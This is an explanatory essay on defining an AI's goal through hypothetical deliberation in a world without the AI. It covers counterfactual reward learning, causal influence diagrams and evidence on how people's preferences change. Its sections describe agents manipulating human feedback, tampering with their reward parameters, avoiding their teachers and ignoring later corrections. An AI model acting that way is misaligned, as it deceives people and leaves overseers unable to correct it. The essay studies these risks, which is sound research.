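# How far verdicts from a hypothetical AI-free world apply to the actual one

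## Defining an AI's goal by what people would decide in a world without it

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims people would endorse. Designers specify a procedure for finding the AI's values, rather than the values themselves, and give the AI the goal of acting on whatever the procedure would yield. One example, from the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. One family of proposals uses a long deliberation by people in a hypothetical world that the AI has never affected. The deliberation doesn't have to take place, because the AI estimates how it would end, much as an executor estimates what a dead client would have wanted done with a house that the will does not mention.

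The AI acts in the actual world, and the longer it acts, the less that world resembles the hypothetical one without it. The people in the hypothetical world may never face the questions the AI has to settle. It is an open question how far their conclusions apply to the actual world.

An optimizing agent, or agent for short, is an AI system that selects actions by how well they score against some standard. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far. The standard may be a reward function, which scores states of the world or whole histories, or a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible world according to how good that world is. The two overlap, but *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes them. A learning system that only maximizes expected reward may hijack its own reward function (researchers call this wireheading),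 whereas a utility function encodes value for states of affairs themselves. An agent with a utility function over the world has no reason to tamper with a reward signal, but someone has to specify that utility function.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) shows why it is hard to specify an AI's goal in code by imagining a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Using other human concepts, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", doesn't solve the problem because those concepts must also be defined, until the definition consists of mathematical operators and addresses in a computer's memory. Bostrom notes that justice, freedom and ecological balance raise similar issues. A programmer who managed to define them all correctly would still have to decide how to trade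 them off against each other.

An agent could instead learn what people value by asking them. If its goal is to bring about whatever people will say they approve of, it can score well by doing what they already approve of or by changing what they approve of, which may be easier. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some ways an agent with a good model of the people it talks to could influence their answers. Without lying, it could put certain questions to certain people, time a question for when they are tired, or use ambiguous wording, leading questions, or hypothetical cases that draw out the answer it wants. Armstrong's example is the trolley problem, in which people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally much alike. If the agent generalizes from a few such cases,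 whoever picks the cases strongly influences the resulting principle.

An AI agent's goal can be defined by what hypothetical people would decide, after careful thought, in a counterfactual world without the agent. These people are the deliberators, and their decision is the verdict, which may be an answer, a ranking, a rule or a full utility function. The counterfactual world starts from a snapshot, a fixed state of people and their surroundings. If the construction works, nothing the agent does can causally change the verdict. This property, called insulation, is the appeal of the approach. Several later proposals seek insulation in other ways. For example, counterfactual reward functions score an agent by what people would have taught it had it not interfered, and question-answer counterfactual intervals use the answer someone would have given had a different question reached them at a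 past date.

### Christiano's 2012 proposal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) gave what was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that an AI could pursue without caveats or restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He explained his motive in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the LessWrong post announcing the work. He thought that while catastrophe was a real threat, people should focus on survival and leave what philosophy they could to someone with more time, who could be hypothetical.

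The construction begins with H, a mathematical description of one human brain. The discussion under the announcement describes defining H through an exhaustive search for a model that explains brain-imaging data. H is then placed in a hypothetical environment, T, which is essentially a terminal connected to a computer of unlimited power. Nobody has to build T, because it can be defined as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with an input tape. The person can run programs for as long as necessary. A program that never finished would leave the person waiting forever, so the definition might cut off anything that takes longer than, say, a million years, though Christiano wanted eventually to allow computations of any length. The person's final output determines the utility function, U, and the agent's goal is to maximize U.

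Christiano expected the person deliberating to begin by making a pleasant place to work and then a community to work with. Its members could be emulations of the same person, emulations of others, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. They would start deciding what should be done only after that.

Nobody could compute U by following this recipe, but this isn't necessary. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line of mathematics but is very hard to calculate exactly. A person can still say a good deal about that number, such as that it is enormous, and Christiano hoped an agent could reason about U in the same way. If people can already see that the deliberators would condemn torture, an agent that reasons as well as people can see it too,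 and will avoid torture long before it knows the rest of U.

A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* challenged this hope with a variation that replaces the imaging data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code from which no one can feasibly recover the original. The definition then begins with a search for the data that match the hash, so U is unchanged. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that U rates torture as bad, but an agent that has only the formal definition cannot. Christiano argued that the agent could use the models people have of one another, or ask them. That seems a fair answer for an agent that already understands people well. But the agent would then need evidence from the actual world to know the verdict, even though the verdict itself does not depend on that evidence.

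On the simplest reading, the process outputs a function that takes a description of the universe and returns a number between 0 and 1. In Christiano's own version, the process returns only a number, which the agent tries to push up. He imagined that the people inside the process could simulate the agent, watch it reason, and set the number accordingly, so the number would depend on the agent's choices even though no signal passes between the worlds. One commenter feared that an agent could exploit this connection to make the people inside return a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another replied that the process should then take no input and output its result without running the agent inside. The process is causally insulated from the agent by construction, but this does not by itself rule out influence through prediction, and people inside the process who simulate the agent take on that risk.

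Christiano did not recommend building any of this. He wrote that he did not consider it an adequate solution to the AI control problem, and he told LessWrong's readers, "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". He claimed that the proposal was precise, which lets critics state their objections concretely. Critics objected that a lone person with unlimited computing power might drift into pleasures and never finish, or might change character while designing the surroundings, so that small early choices decide the outcome. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in the model of the brain is a hidden moral decision. For example, leaving out hunger removes a source of bad temper and perhaps also part of the basis of sympathy.

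These objections concern whether the deliberation would go well. Even if it went perfectly, it would take place in a different world from the one in which the agent acts.

### Insulation and relevance

Let s be the snapshot and let h′ be the counterfactual history, everything that happens in the counterfactual world from the snapshot until the deliberators finish. Let h be the actual history, the one in which the agent acts. If D stands for the deliberation, the verdict is

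V = D(s, h′).

If V is a utility function, then V(h) is the score it assigns to the actual history h. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of V(h).

Insulation requires that V not depend on h. The formula meets this requirement because h is not an input to D. If the agent switches to another policy, h and its grade change, but V stays the same. Relevance requires that V suit h. For choices that come up in the actual world, V should give the grades that careful people who knew that world would stand by. The formula does not ensure this. Letting people deliberate in the actual world, so that V = D(s, h), could ensure it, but then the agent's policy would affect both h and V, and the agent would have a reason to try everything on Armstrong's list.

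The two requirements are compatible. A single fixed V could suit every history the agent might bring about, provided the deliberators had thought of them all or had found principles that extend correctly to the ones they missed. That is a lot to ask, and it gets harder the larger the agent's effects, because the actual history h then diverges further from the AI-free history h′. The agents most worth building have large effects, so a verdict from h′ is most likely to fit badly for them.

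The values that would emerge from h′ depend on what happens in it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* remarked that people's fundamental norms seem to leave their actual moral views very under-determined, and that the environment, in particular the status games they take part in, plays a big role. Christiano conceded something similar about his own setup. A person who found an apparently infinite computer would realize that the situation was hypothetical, and he expected his own views about the moral standing of hypothetical people to change as a result.

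Suppose an agent runs a country's medical research from year 0 and in year 6 develops a drug that doubles healthy lifespan. In the counterfactual world, where researchers work without the agent, no such drug exists by year 30, and nobody there has asked who should get it first.

The dates are invented, but the gap between them is in line with what some developers expect. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, in a passage that Lockwood quotes. At that roughly tenfold acceleration, six years of the agent's research would match sixty years of unaided work. At half that rate, they would match thirty. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and his figures are a forecast, so they show only that people in the industry take a gap of this size seriously.

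Supply is short in year 6, and the agent has to allocate the first doses. If its goal depends on what the country's actual citizens come to think, it can influence their views by choosing which patients appear in the news, or by putting the question to the old on one day and to the young on another. With an insulated verdict it has no reason to do this, but it has to apply a standard made by people who never faced the choice. Suppose they ranked medical treatments by the healthy years gained, which worked tolerably well for treatments that add a few months. Suppose also that people stay healthy until 65 and that the drug doubles whatever healthy years remain. A dose then gives a 20-year-old 45 extra years and a 60-year-old five, so the young get every early dose. If supply catches up after ten years, a 20-year-old who had to wait would still gain 35 years, while a 60-year-old would gain none.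 Perhaps the deliberators would accept that result on reflection, but they have not considered it, and the agent would be applying their rule to a case they did not make it for.

Having the deliberators judge actions instead of whole worlds makes their task easier, but it does not remove the difference between the histories. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers both approaches. He first defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, and then defines the utility of an action in the same way. He observes that possible worlds are vast and that people might have to become very different to evaluate them, whereas actions are "close to home". He also argues that the reflection need be no wiser than the agent it guides, because consequences that the agent cannot foresee cannot influence its choice. But to grade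 the action of sending the first doses to people over 60, the deliberators still need to know that there are doses, how the drug works and how fast supply will grow, which are all facts about h.

The problem came up in the first discussion of Christiano's proposal. A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked what would happen once people had modified themselves far beyond the brain that H describes. The reply was that H only starts the process, and the unlimited computer may eventually simulate many exotic minds, including the kinds that people turn into. The reader objected that no one runs those simulations and the agent mostly reasons about them, so as time passes "U becomes increasingly obsolete".

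The deliberations don't become obsolete just because nobody runs them, since U has a definite value whether or not anyone computes it, as does the number of primes below a given limit. But the agent still has to estimate what the deliberators would say about minds and inventions remote from anything it has seen people judge, and those estimates may well be poor. The deliberators could simulate a world with a longevity drug, but nothing would identify it as the actual world among the countless others they could simulate. With unlimited computing power, they could cover all of these worlds, at least in principle. A society that deliberates for thirty ordinary years lacks that power, and unless somebody there happens to imagine the drug, its verdict will contain nothing about who should get the first doses.

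## Cutting the agent's influence also cuts out later corrections

In the drug example, the citizens of the actual world are best placed to notice that a ranking by healthy years treats 60-year-olds badly, because they watch the agent hand out the doses. They might well want to correct its goal. Whether their correction would count depends on how the designers cut the agent's influence over the verdict. The clearest account of this comes from research on reward learning, in which an agent works out its reward function from what people tell it.

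Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the options with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. But the designers could also tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an hour had they never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

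### Learning under a fixed policy

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function it arrives at depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions may uncover those facts but cannot change the result. Their example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals what both think. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

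A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent be unable to change the average reward function it expects to learn. A chess example shows why this is too weak. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. The process is still unriggable, because white and black each have a one-half chance of being the side whose win is rewarded. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

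Armstrong and colleagues can turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. They pick a default policy, a fixed way of acting that does no optimizing, and ask what the process would have concluded if the agent had followed it. Let μ stand for the facts about the environment, π₀ for the default policy and h′ for a history that could result from it. Let L(R, h′) be the probability that the original learning process settles on reward function R after h′. The new process gives R the weight

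W(R, μ) = Σ P(h′ | π₀, μ) · L(R, h′),

where the sum runs over all the histories h′. The actual history h is missing from this formula, just as it is missing from V = D(s, h′). It comes in only because the agent is unsure of μ, and h is evidence about μ. In practice the agent averages W(R, μ) over the environments it might be in, counting each by its probability given h. In the envelope example, π₀ amounts to the agent staying switched off.

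They then compared a standard learner with its counterfactual version on a board four squares by three. Money lies above the agent's starting square and a stethoscope below it. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 if the goal is banking, the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is medicine, and every move costs 0.1. The standard learner takes its goal from the first parent it reaches, and until then it treats the two goals as equally likely. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy.

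| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor"; the agent knows this | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor"; the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own reckoning, −0.1 in truth | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 by its own reckoning, 2.45 in truth | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
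| Both agree, but on either career with equal probability | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The standard agent behaves worst when it knows that both parents will say doctor. Any answer would commit it to the goal with a reward of 1, so it avoids asking and takes the money, which it still values at half of 10. The counterfactual agent gains nothing from such manipulation. When the parents are sure to agree, it asks the father, who is nearer, because his answer reveals what the mother would have said.

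Armstrong and colleagues define the mother's answer as correct, so "in truth" means according to her. The score of 2.45 therefore measures how often the standard agent departs from her advice, not whether her advice is better. The experiment does show that the construction removes the agent's reasons to manipulate or avoid its teachers. But if the father had learned something relevant that morning that the mother did not know, the counterfactual agent would still follow her answer.

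### Causal influence diagrams

Incentives of this kind are easy to misjudge, so researchers often draw them as causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for the utility it tries to maximize, and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the node it starts from may affect the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the node it starts from when it decides. For a system that recommends posts on a website, arrows run from the posts to the user's opinions, from the opinions to the number of clicks, and directly from the posts to the clicks.

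In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define when an agent has an incentive to control a variable X. Suppose the agent changed its decision, but only X responded to that change directly, and everything else responded only to the change in X. If the agent's expected utility would change, it has an incentive to control X. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) runs from the decision through X to the utility. For a recommender, the user's opinions lie on such a path, so it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

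An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, and the effect could be zero. A diagram can therefore establish that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out.

The designers can remove the recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for something those changes can't affect. They could train a separate model of what the user liked at the start, and score the system by the clicks this model predicts. Koen Holtman, who works on similar agent designs, gives an example in a comment under *counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. A system shows five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each cat post the user reaches has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda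 post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get just under 1. A system that scores posts by the user's original opinions gives every panda post a 40% chance and predicts about 0.66 clicks from the five, so it shows the cat posts.

The arrow from posts to opinions is still there, however. If every available post changes people's minds about something, the system will change their minds whatever its goal is. Armstrong and Gorman also worry that if the user's opinions are correlated with something else that still affects the score, the system may learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the opinions. The researchers behind the diagrams accepted that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect, and they renamed their concept the "instrumental control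 incentive" to make this clear. An insulated agent may therefore still change the people around it a great deal, though it has no reason to do so for the sake of a better score.

### Rocks, diamonds and a second world

The same method works when the agent's own reward function is at risk. Everitt and colleagues use a board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each either −1 or +1, determine the reward for each rock and each diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the numbers to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also step on two other squares that flip the numbers directly. An ordinary learning agent does best by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything. On the diagram, one arrow runs from the agent's action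 to the numbers, and another runs from the numbers to its later rewards.

To remove this path, they draw a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most nodes. One copy shows the actual world, where the agent picks its own actions, and the other shows what would have happened if the default policy had picked them. The agent's reward depends on the actual positions of the rocks and diamonds but on the counterfactual values of the two numbers. The agent can still get reward by moving the objects, which is the work the user wants done. But no directed path leads from its actions to the counterfactual numbers, so flipping the actual ones doesn't increase its reward.

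In the example, the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user sets the numbers, it can predict that the user would have come to reward diamonds under this policy. It then collects diamonds, whatever the actual numbers are.

The actual numbers still matter because the agent can observe them and act on what it sees, so the diagram contains a path from the actual numbers to the agent's later decisions and from there to its reward. When every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to learn more from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes the same distinction for a fitness tracker, where an agent could gain directly from more physical activity but from better firmware only through the information it provides.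 Everitt and colleagues warn that even this motive could lead an agent to act badly, for instance by interrogating the user by force to find out what they would have wanted.

This example favours the method. The reward function is wrong from the start, the user already knows what it should be, and the default policy takes the agent straight to the user. The correction therefore also happens in the counterfactual world, and the agent obeys it. If a fault came to light only because of what the agent had done, the correction would not happen in that world.

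### A correction with a weight of 0.02

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore an actual update to its reward function if people would not have made that update under the default policy.

One possible default policy in the country with the longevity drug is that nobody ever switches the agent on. Under the citizens' original ranking, an early dose scores 45 for a 20-year-old and 5 for a 60-year-old. By year 8 they have seen where the doses go, and they revise the ranking to favour patients who would gain nothing from a later dose. A dose now scores 20 for the 20-year-old and 40 for the 60-year-old.

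The chance of such a revision is 0.9 in the actual world, where everyone can see the problem. It is 0.02 in the AI-free world, where the question comes up only if a novelist or a philosophy seminar invents it. The original learning process adopts the new ranking in exactly those histories in which people revise, so by the formula above, W for the new ranking is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. The agent scores a dose for the 20-year-old at 0.98 × 45 + 0.02 × 20 = 44.5, and a dose for the 60-year-old at 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.7. The young therefore keep getting every dose, and the new ranking would need a weight of more than two-thirds to change that.

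The citizens' actual revision makes little difference, because it is only weak evidence of what they would have decided without the agent. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that fairness matters to them very much or only moderately. If it matters very much, they were certain to revise in the actual world and had a 0.03 chance of revising in the AI-free one. If it matters moderately, the chances were 0.8 and 0.01. The average chances are therefore 0.9 and 0.02. Seeing the revision raises the probability that they care very much from 0.5 to 1/1.8, or about 0.56, which raises the weight of the new ranking from 0.02 to about 0.021.

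Everitt and colleagues prove more generally in *Agent Incentives* that an optimal agent needs to respond to an event only if the event reaches it through an observation that helps it choose better. They note that designers would want an AI to have such a reason to respond to its shutdown button. In the twin network, an actual revision helps the agent only as evidence about the counterfactual one, so an agent that already understood the citizens perfectly would lose nothing by ignoring what they decided.

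The same design does protect the citizens from manipulation. An ordinary learner, which adopts whatever the citizens currently think, can score 45 a dose under the old ranking but only 40 under the new one, so it gains by talking them out of the revision. The counterfactual agent has no such motive, since its weight stays near 0.02 either way. But the formula depends only on how often people would revise in the counterfactual history. Revisions that the agent talked people into and revisions they reached through experience are both rare there, even though both occur in the actual history, so the formula does not distinguish between them.

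This matters when the counterfactual is about something that differs between the two worlds. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it is rewarded for sales, its best policy is to give everybody a wristband, with an expected reward of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by how old people look. The fix is to reward it for serving guests who would have had a wristband if it had checked every ID. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. This works very well for a guest's age, which is the same in both worlds, but the citizens' opinion of the ranking differs between them because it depends on what they have been through.

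Armstrong and O'Rourke say the method is not useful if people are to control the agent in the actual world. For that, they propose tying the reward to actual events whose probability the agent cannot change, such as a random human check on one guest in a hundred. It is hard to think of an equivalent for the drug, because the agent's work affects nearly everything the citizens might base a decision on.

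Designers could choose a default policy that does more. If the default were to develop the drug, hand it over to the health ministry and then stop, people in the counterfactual world would face the shortage too, and many more of them would revise their verdicts. But the designers would have to foresee the drug, or at least something like it. And a default policy is appealing because it hardly affects what people come to want, which becomes less true as the policy does more. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about uninfluenceable learning in general. They say that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Late corrections are modifications of this kind. Other designs try to keep some of them, for example by cutting only the paths through things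 that are easy to manipulate, or by letting people replace the learning process itself.

### The same people in both worlds

So far the agent has known the figure of 0.02. In reality it would have to estimate that figure, which Everitt and colleagues say requires the mechanisms that produce the reward function to be learnable, stable, and the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. This condition is easy to meet on the board with the rocks and diamonds. The user resets the numbers whenever the agent visits, and an agent that has seen this once can apply the same rule to a world in which it followed the default policy.

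Current work on learned simulators relies on a similar idea. In *Look Back* (2026), an agent compares what happened with what a model predicts would have happened had the agent acted differently. The two cases share the same chance events and differ only in the action, so some of the model's errors cancel out. Under suitable conditions, the rest stay within a fixed multiple of the model's own error. That guarantee covers a single step from a situation the agent has just observed. An agent predicting what a country would conclude after thirty years without it has to chain together a very large number of steps and observes none of the situations along the way.

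Divergence between the worlds makes the estimate harder in two ways. First, even if people's way of forming opinions never changed, the agent would have to work out how they respond to conditions it has not seen. Second, their way of forming opinions may also change. By year 20, every adult has lived with the drug for fourteen years. People who expect to be healthy at 90 may think differently about waiting, inheritance and what the old are owed, so what the agent learns by watching them may not hold for people who expect their health to fail at 65. How fast such attitudes shift is an empirical question. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) lists as a limitation of its approach that causal diagrams cannot easily express causal relationships that change over time.

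Adding a node for how long people expect to live would treat the change as part of the circumstances. The mechanism would then be the same in both worlds, with expected lifespan as one of its inputs. But the agent would need to know how opinions depend on that input and on every other input its work has altered, and it has only one country to learn from.

Recommender systems face a small version of this problem. Everitt and colleagues require that the click model predict what the original user would have clicked on, without the effects of posts the user has read since. Holtman doubts that anyone could build such a model accurately from one person's past clicks. A real system would have to pool data from many users, most of whom have already seen its recommendations, and it would then be very hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones. One proposed remedy is to learn from users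 who have each seen only a single post, although this discards most of the data. Once the drug is on sale, a country has no comparable group of people with so little exposure. The agent can go back to records from before year 0, which its work has not affected, but they contain little information about a shortage that nobody had yet imagined.

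## What goes out of date, and how fast

A verdict goes out of date when people in the actual world gain a fact, question, concept or experience that the deliberators lacked. Giving the deliberators more time to think makes up for some of these gaps better than others.

### Facts, questions, concepts and experience

The deliberators lack facts about the longevity drug, such as how fast the factories can make it. With the ten-year wait assumed earlier, a 60-year-old loses the whole benefit. With a one-year wait, a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would each lose one healthy year, so it would hardly matter who went first. Longer deliberation cannot settle how long the wait is. The deliberators might invent the drug themselves around year 60, but they would then learn about their own factories, not the actual ones. Missing facts need not do much harm, though, because the agent knows them and can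 supply them if the verdict leaves a place for them.

Even if deliberators had all the facts, they might never ask who should get the first doses. They could raise that question without any contact with the actual world, so more time helps here, but slowly. In the earlier example, people had a 2% chance of revising their ranking over thirty years of AI-free history. If the chance were the same in every thirty-year period, the total would be 18% after 300 years and would reach 50% after about a thousand.

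Even when the deliberators consider the right question, their concepts can be too ambiguous to apply in the actual world. Suppose they decided that old people should go first whenever a treatment is scarce. In their world people are old at about 65, when their health fails. In the actual world in year 54, one 68-year-old may have taken the drug at 20 and have 42 healthy years left, while another took it at 60 and has two. "Old" could refer to age, failing health or having few good years left. In the AI-free world these pick out nearly the same people, so nobody has to decide which one counts. "Generation" becomes just as unclear when great-grandparents still work.

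Longer deliberation can repair some of this, since philosophers do draw distinctions before anyone needs them. But people often discover which distinction they need only by running into the cases. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, a project that uses language models to study moral change, describe new concepts as a foundational problem for learning about moral progress from historical data. A trend in existing attitudes is fairly easy to extend. A new concept is not, and they think new concepts have been a main driver of moral progress. (Work on concept extrapolation tries to get the agent itself to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases.)

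The gap in experience is the hardest to close by thinking. The country's adults live with the drug for years, while the deliberators can at best imagine doing so. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gathers evidence from psychology and economics that such differences matter. The conditions people grow up in shape their core values. People come to value an option more after they have chosen it, especially if they were unsure at first. And according to some theories of ageing, people's priorities change with their sense of how much time they have left, which the drug would alter.

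People are poor at imagining what they will want later, because they tend to assume that they will go on wanting what they want now. Psychologists call this projection bias, and Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, use it to explain why patients' earlier wishes often differ from their later ones. People also misjudge the values of other periods. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), 240 participants interacted with a language model trained on text from before 1930. The paper reports that people overestimate past people's moral values in several categories.

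Thinking for longer will not make up for the deliberators' lack of experience with the drug unless they have the computing power to live through simulated decades with it. It will also make them less like the people whose questions they are supposed to answer, because they will grow older and bring up children in a world without the drug while they think.

### The same kidney patients, two days later

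Some changes of mind take only days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured such changes by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a question much like the one about the drug. They recruited 1,410 laypeople for up to five sessions of about 22 minutes each. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Many dropped out or failed attention checks, so the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

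In each session a participant judged 60 pairs of hypothetical patients. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides, so that participants would not recognize them. The features split seven to one between the patients in the two easiest pairs and four to four in the two with the most conflict.

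On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more conflict. Random answers would have produced a rate of 34% to 38%, depending on the number of sessions. Most people were therefore much more consistent than if they had been guessing, but on the pairs with more conflict, a single answer did not reliably predict what the same person would choose two days later.

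People can change an answer without changing how they decide. To look for the deeper change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Each model weights the patients' features and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher weighted total. They then measured how often the models from two sessions gave the same prediction on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. This fall is still the best sign of real change in the study. Careless answering would also lower agreement, but unless people became more careless, it would do so as much after two days as after eight.

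The change was concentrated in some of the participants. Keswani and colleagues split them at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people with steady answers and steady models, 153 with neither, 49 with steady answers but shifting models, and 55 with the reverse. The researchers also trained a small neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later answers. If the logarithms in their regression are natural ones, the estimated error rate of networks trained on the first session rose over 240 further questions from about 24% to about 31% for the 153 unsteady people, and from 14% to 17% for the 147 steady people. Networks trained on the second session showed no clear decline in accuracy for the unsteady group.

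Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are more than random noise. People changed their answers more often when they found a pair hard, when they weighed more features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. But fixed values with a constant amount of noise would also produce more changed answers on hard pairs. Suppose someone's weights never change, but they apply them a little erratically. Under the formula the researchers use to define difficulty, this person picks the patient with the higher total 95% of the time if the totals differ by 3, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.5.

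The shifts in the fitted models are harder to attribute to noise, but they have more than one possible explanation. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should arguably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had thought it through, yet their choices could look the same either way. People with unsteady answers kept using many features and changing the weights, perhaps because they had not yet formed a view, or because they treated each case on its own merits. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone do not distinguish these explanations, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

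As far as anyone knows, the participants met no new treatment and had no new experience of kidney failure during those eight days, so nothing had made their verdicts stale. The 6% to 20% is therefore better read as a background rate, which would show up even between two groups of deliberators with identical histories. A long deliberation would presumably average much of it out, but anyone comparing verdicts from year 0 and year 30 would have to subtract it before attributing the remaining difference to what happened in between.

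### Wishes made before the illness gets worse

An advance directive in medicine is something like a verdict from a snapshot. People state which treatments they would want if they later became unable to decide, and those wishes then determine their care, often in a state of health they had never experienced when they stated them. Most of the evidence on how well such wishes last comes from asking patients the same questions again.

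Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 seriously ill patients. In each study, researchers asked at least twice about the aims of care, life-sustaining treatment or where the patient would like to die. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their minds at least once. Earlier reviews had found such wishes stable, but they relied on studies in which researchers asked only twice, a short time apart.

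Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, the share of patients who changed their minds was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. The length of the follow-up made no measurable difference. That looks more like fluctuation than drift, because if wishes drifted steadily, longer studies should find more change. Suppose instead that each patient has a 10% chance of giving an unusual answer at any later round. Then 10% of patients would appear to change their minds after one later round and 47% after six, whether the rounds were a week or a year apart. Fifteen studies are too few to rule out a slow drift as well. The overall figures may also be somewhat inflated, because the reviewers used the highest estimate where a study gave several.

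Two extreme cases fit the same interpretation. Researchers who asked terminally ill patients every twelve hours about their will to live found that it rose and fell with the patients' health and mood. In another study, researchers asked patients about their goals only twice in six years, and fewer than a quarter had changed them.

Some of the changes resemble the gaps in the drug example. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch towards wanting to die at home, apparently because of that experience. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment, so a missing fact seems to have contributed.

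How long a wish lasts also depends on its subject. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an illness. Only 61% kept the same rating for the importance of extending life, whereas at least 80% did so for each of five other aims, such as being comfortable or staying independent. The sample was small, and the 61% figure is based on 54 people. Even so, the result raises a doubt about the deliberators' ranking in the drug example, because ranking treatments by healthy years gained depends on how much people value a longer life.

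These findings may not apply to a whole country. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most research on how older people's wishes change has studied white people living in the community in North America or Europe. Patients near the end of life also go through larger changes in a few months than most citizens do.

### Decades and centuries

For whole societies, the best record is the World Values Survey, which has repeated many of its questions in successive waves of interviews. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses it to trace 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023 on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. On average, countries lie 0.40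 units from the centre of the map.

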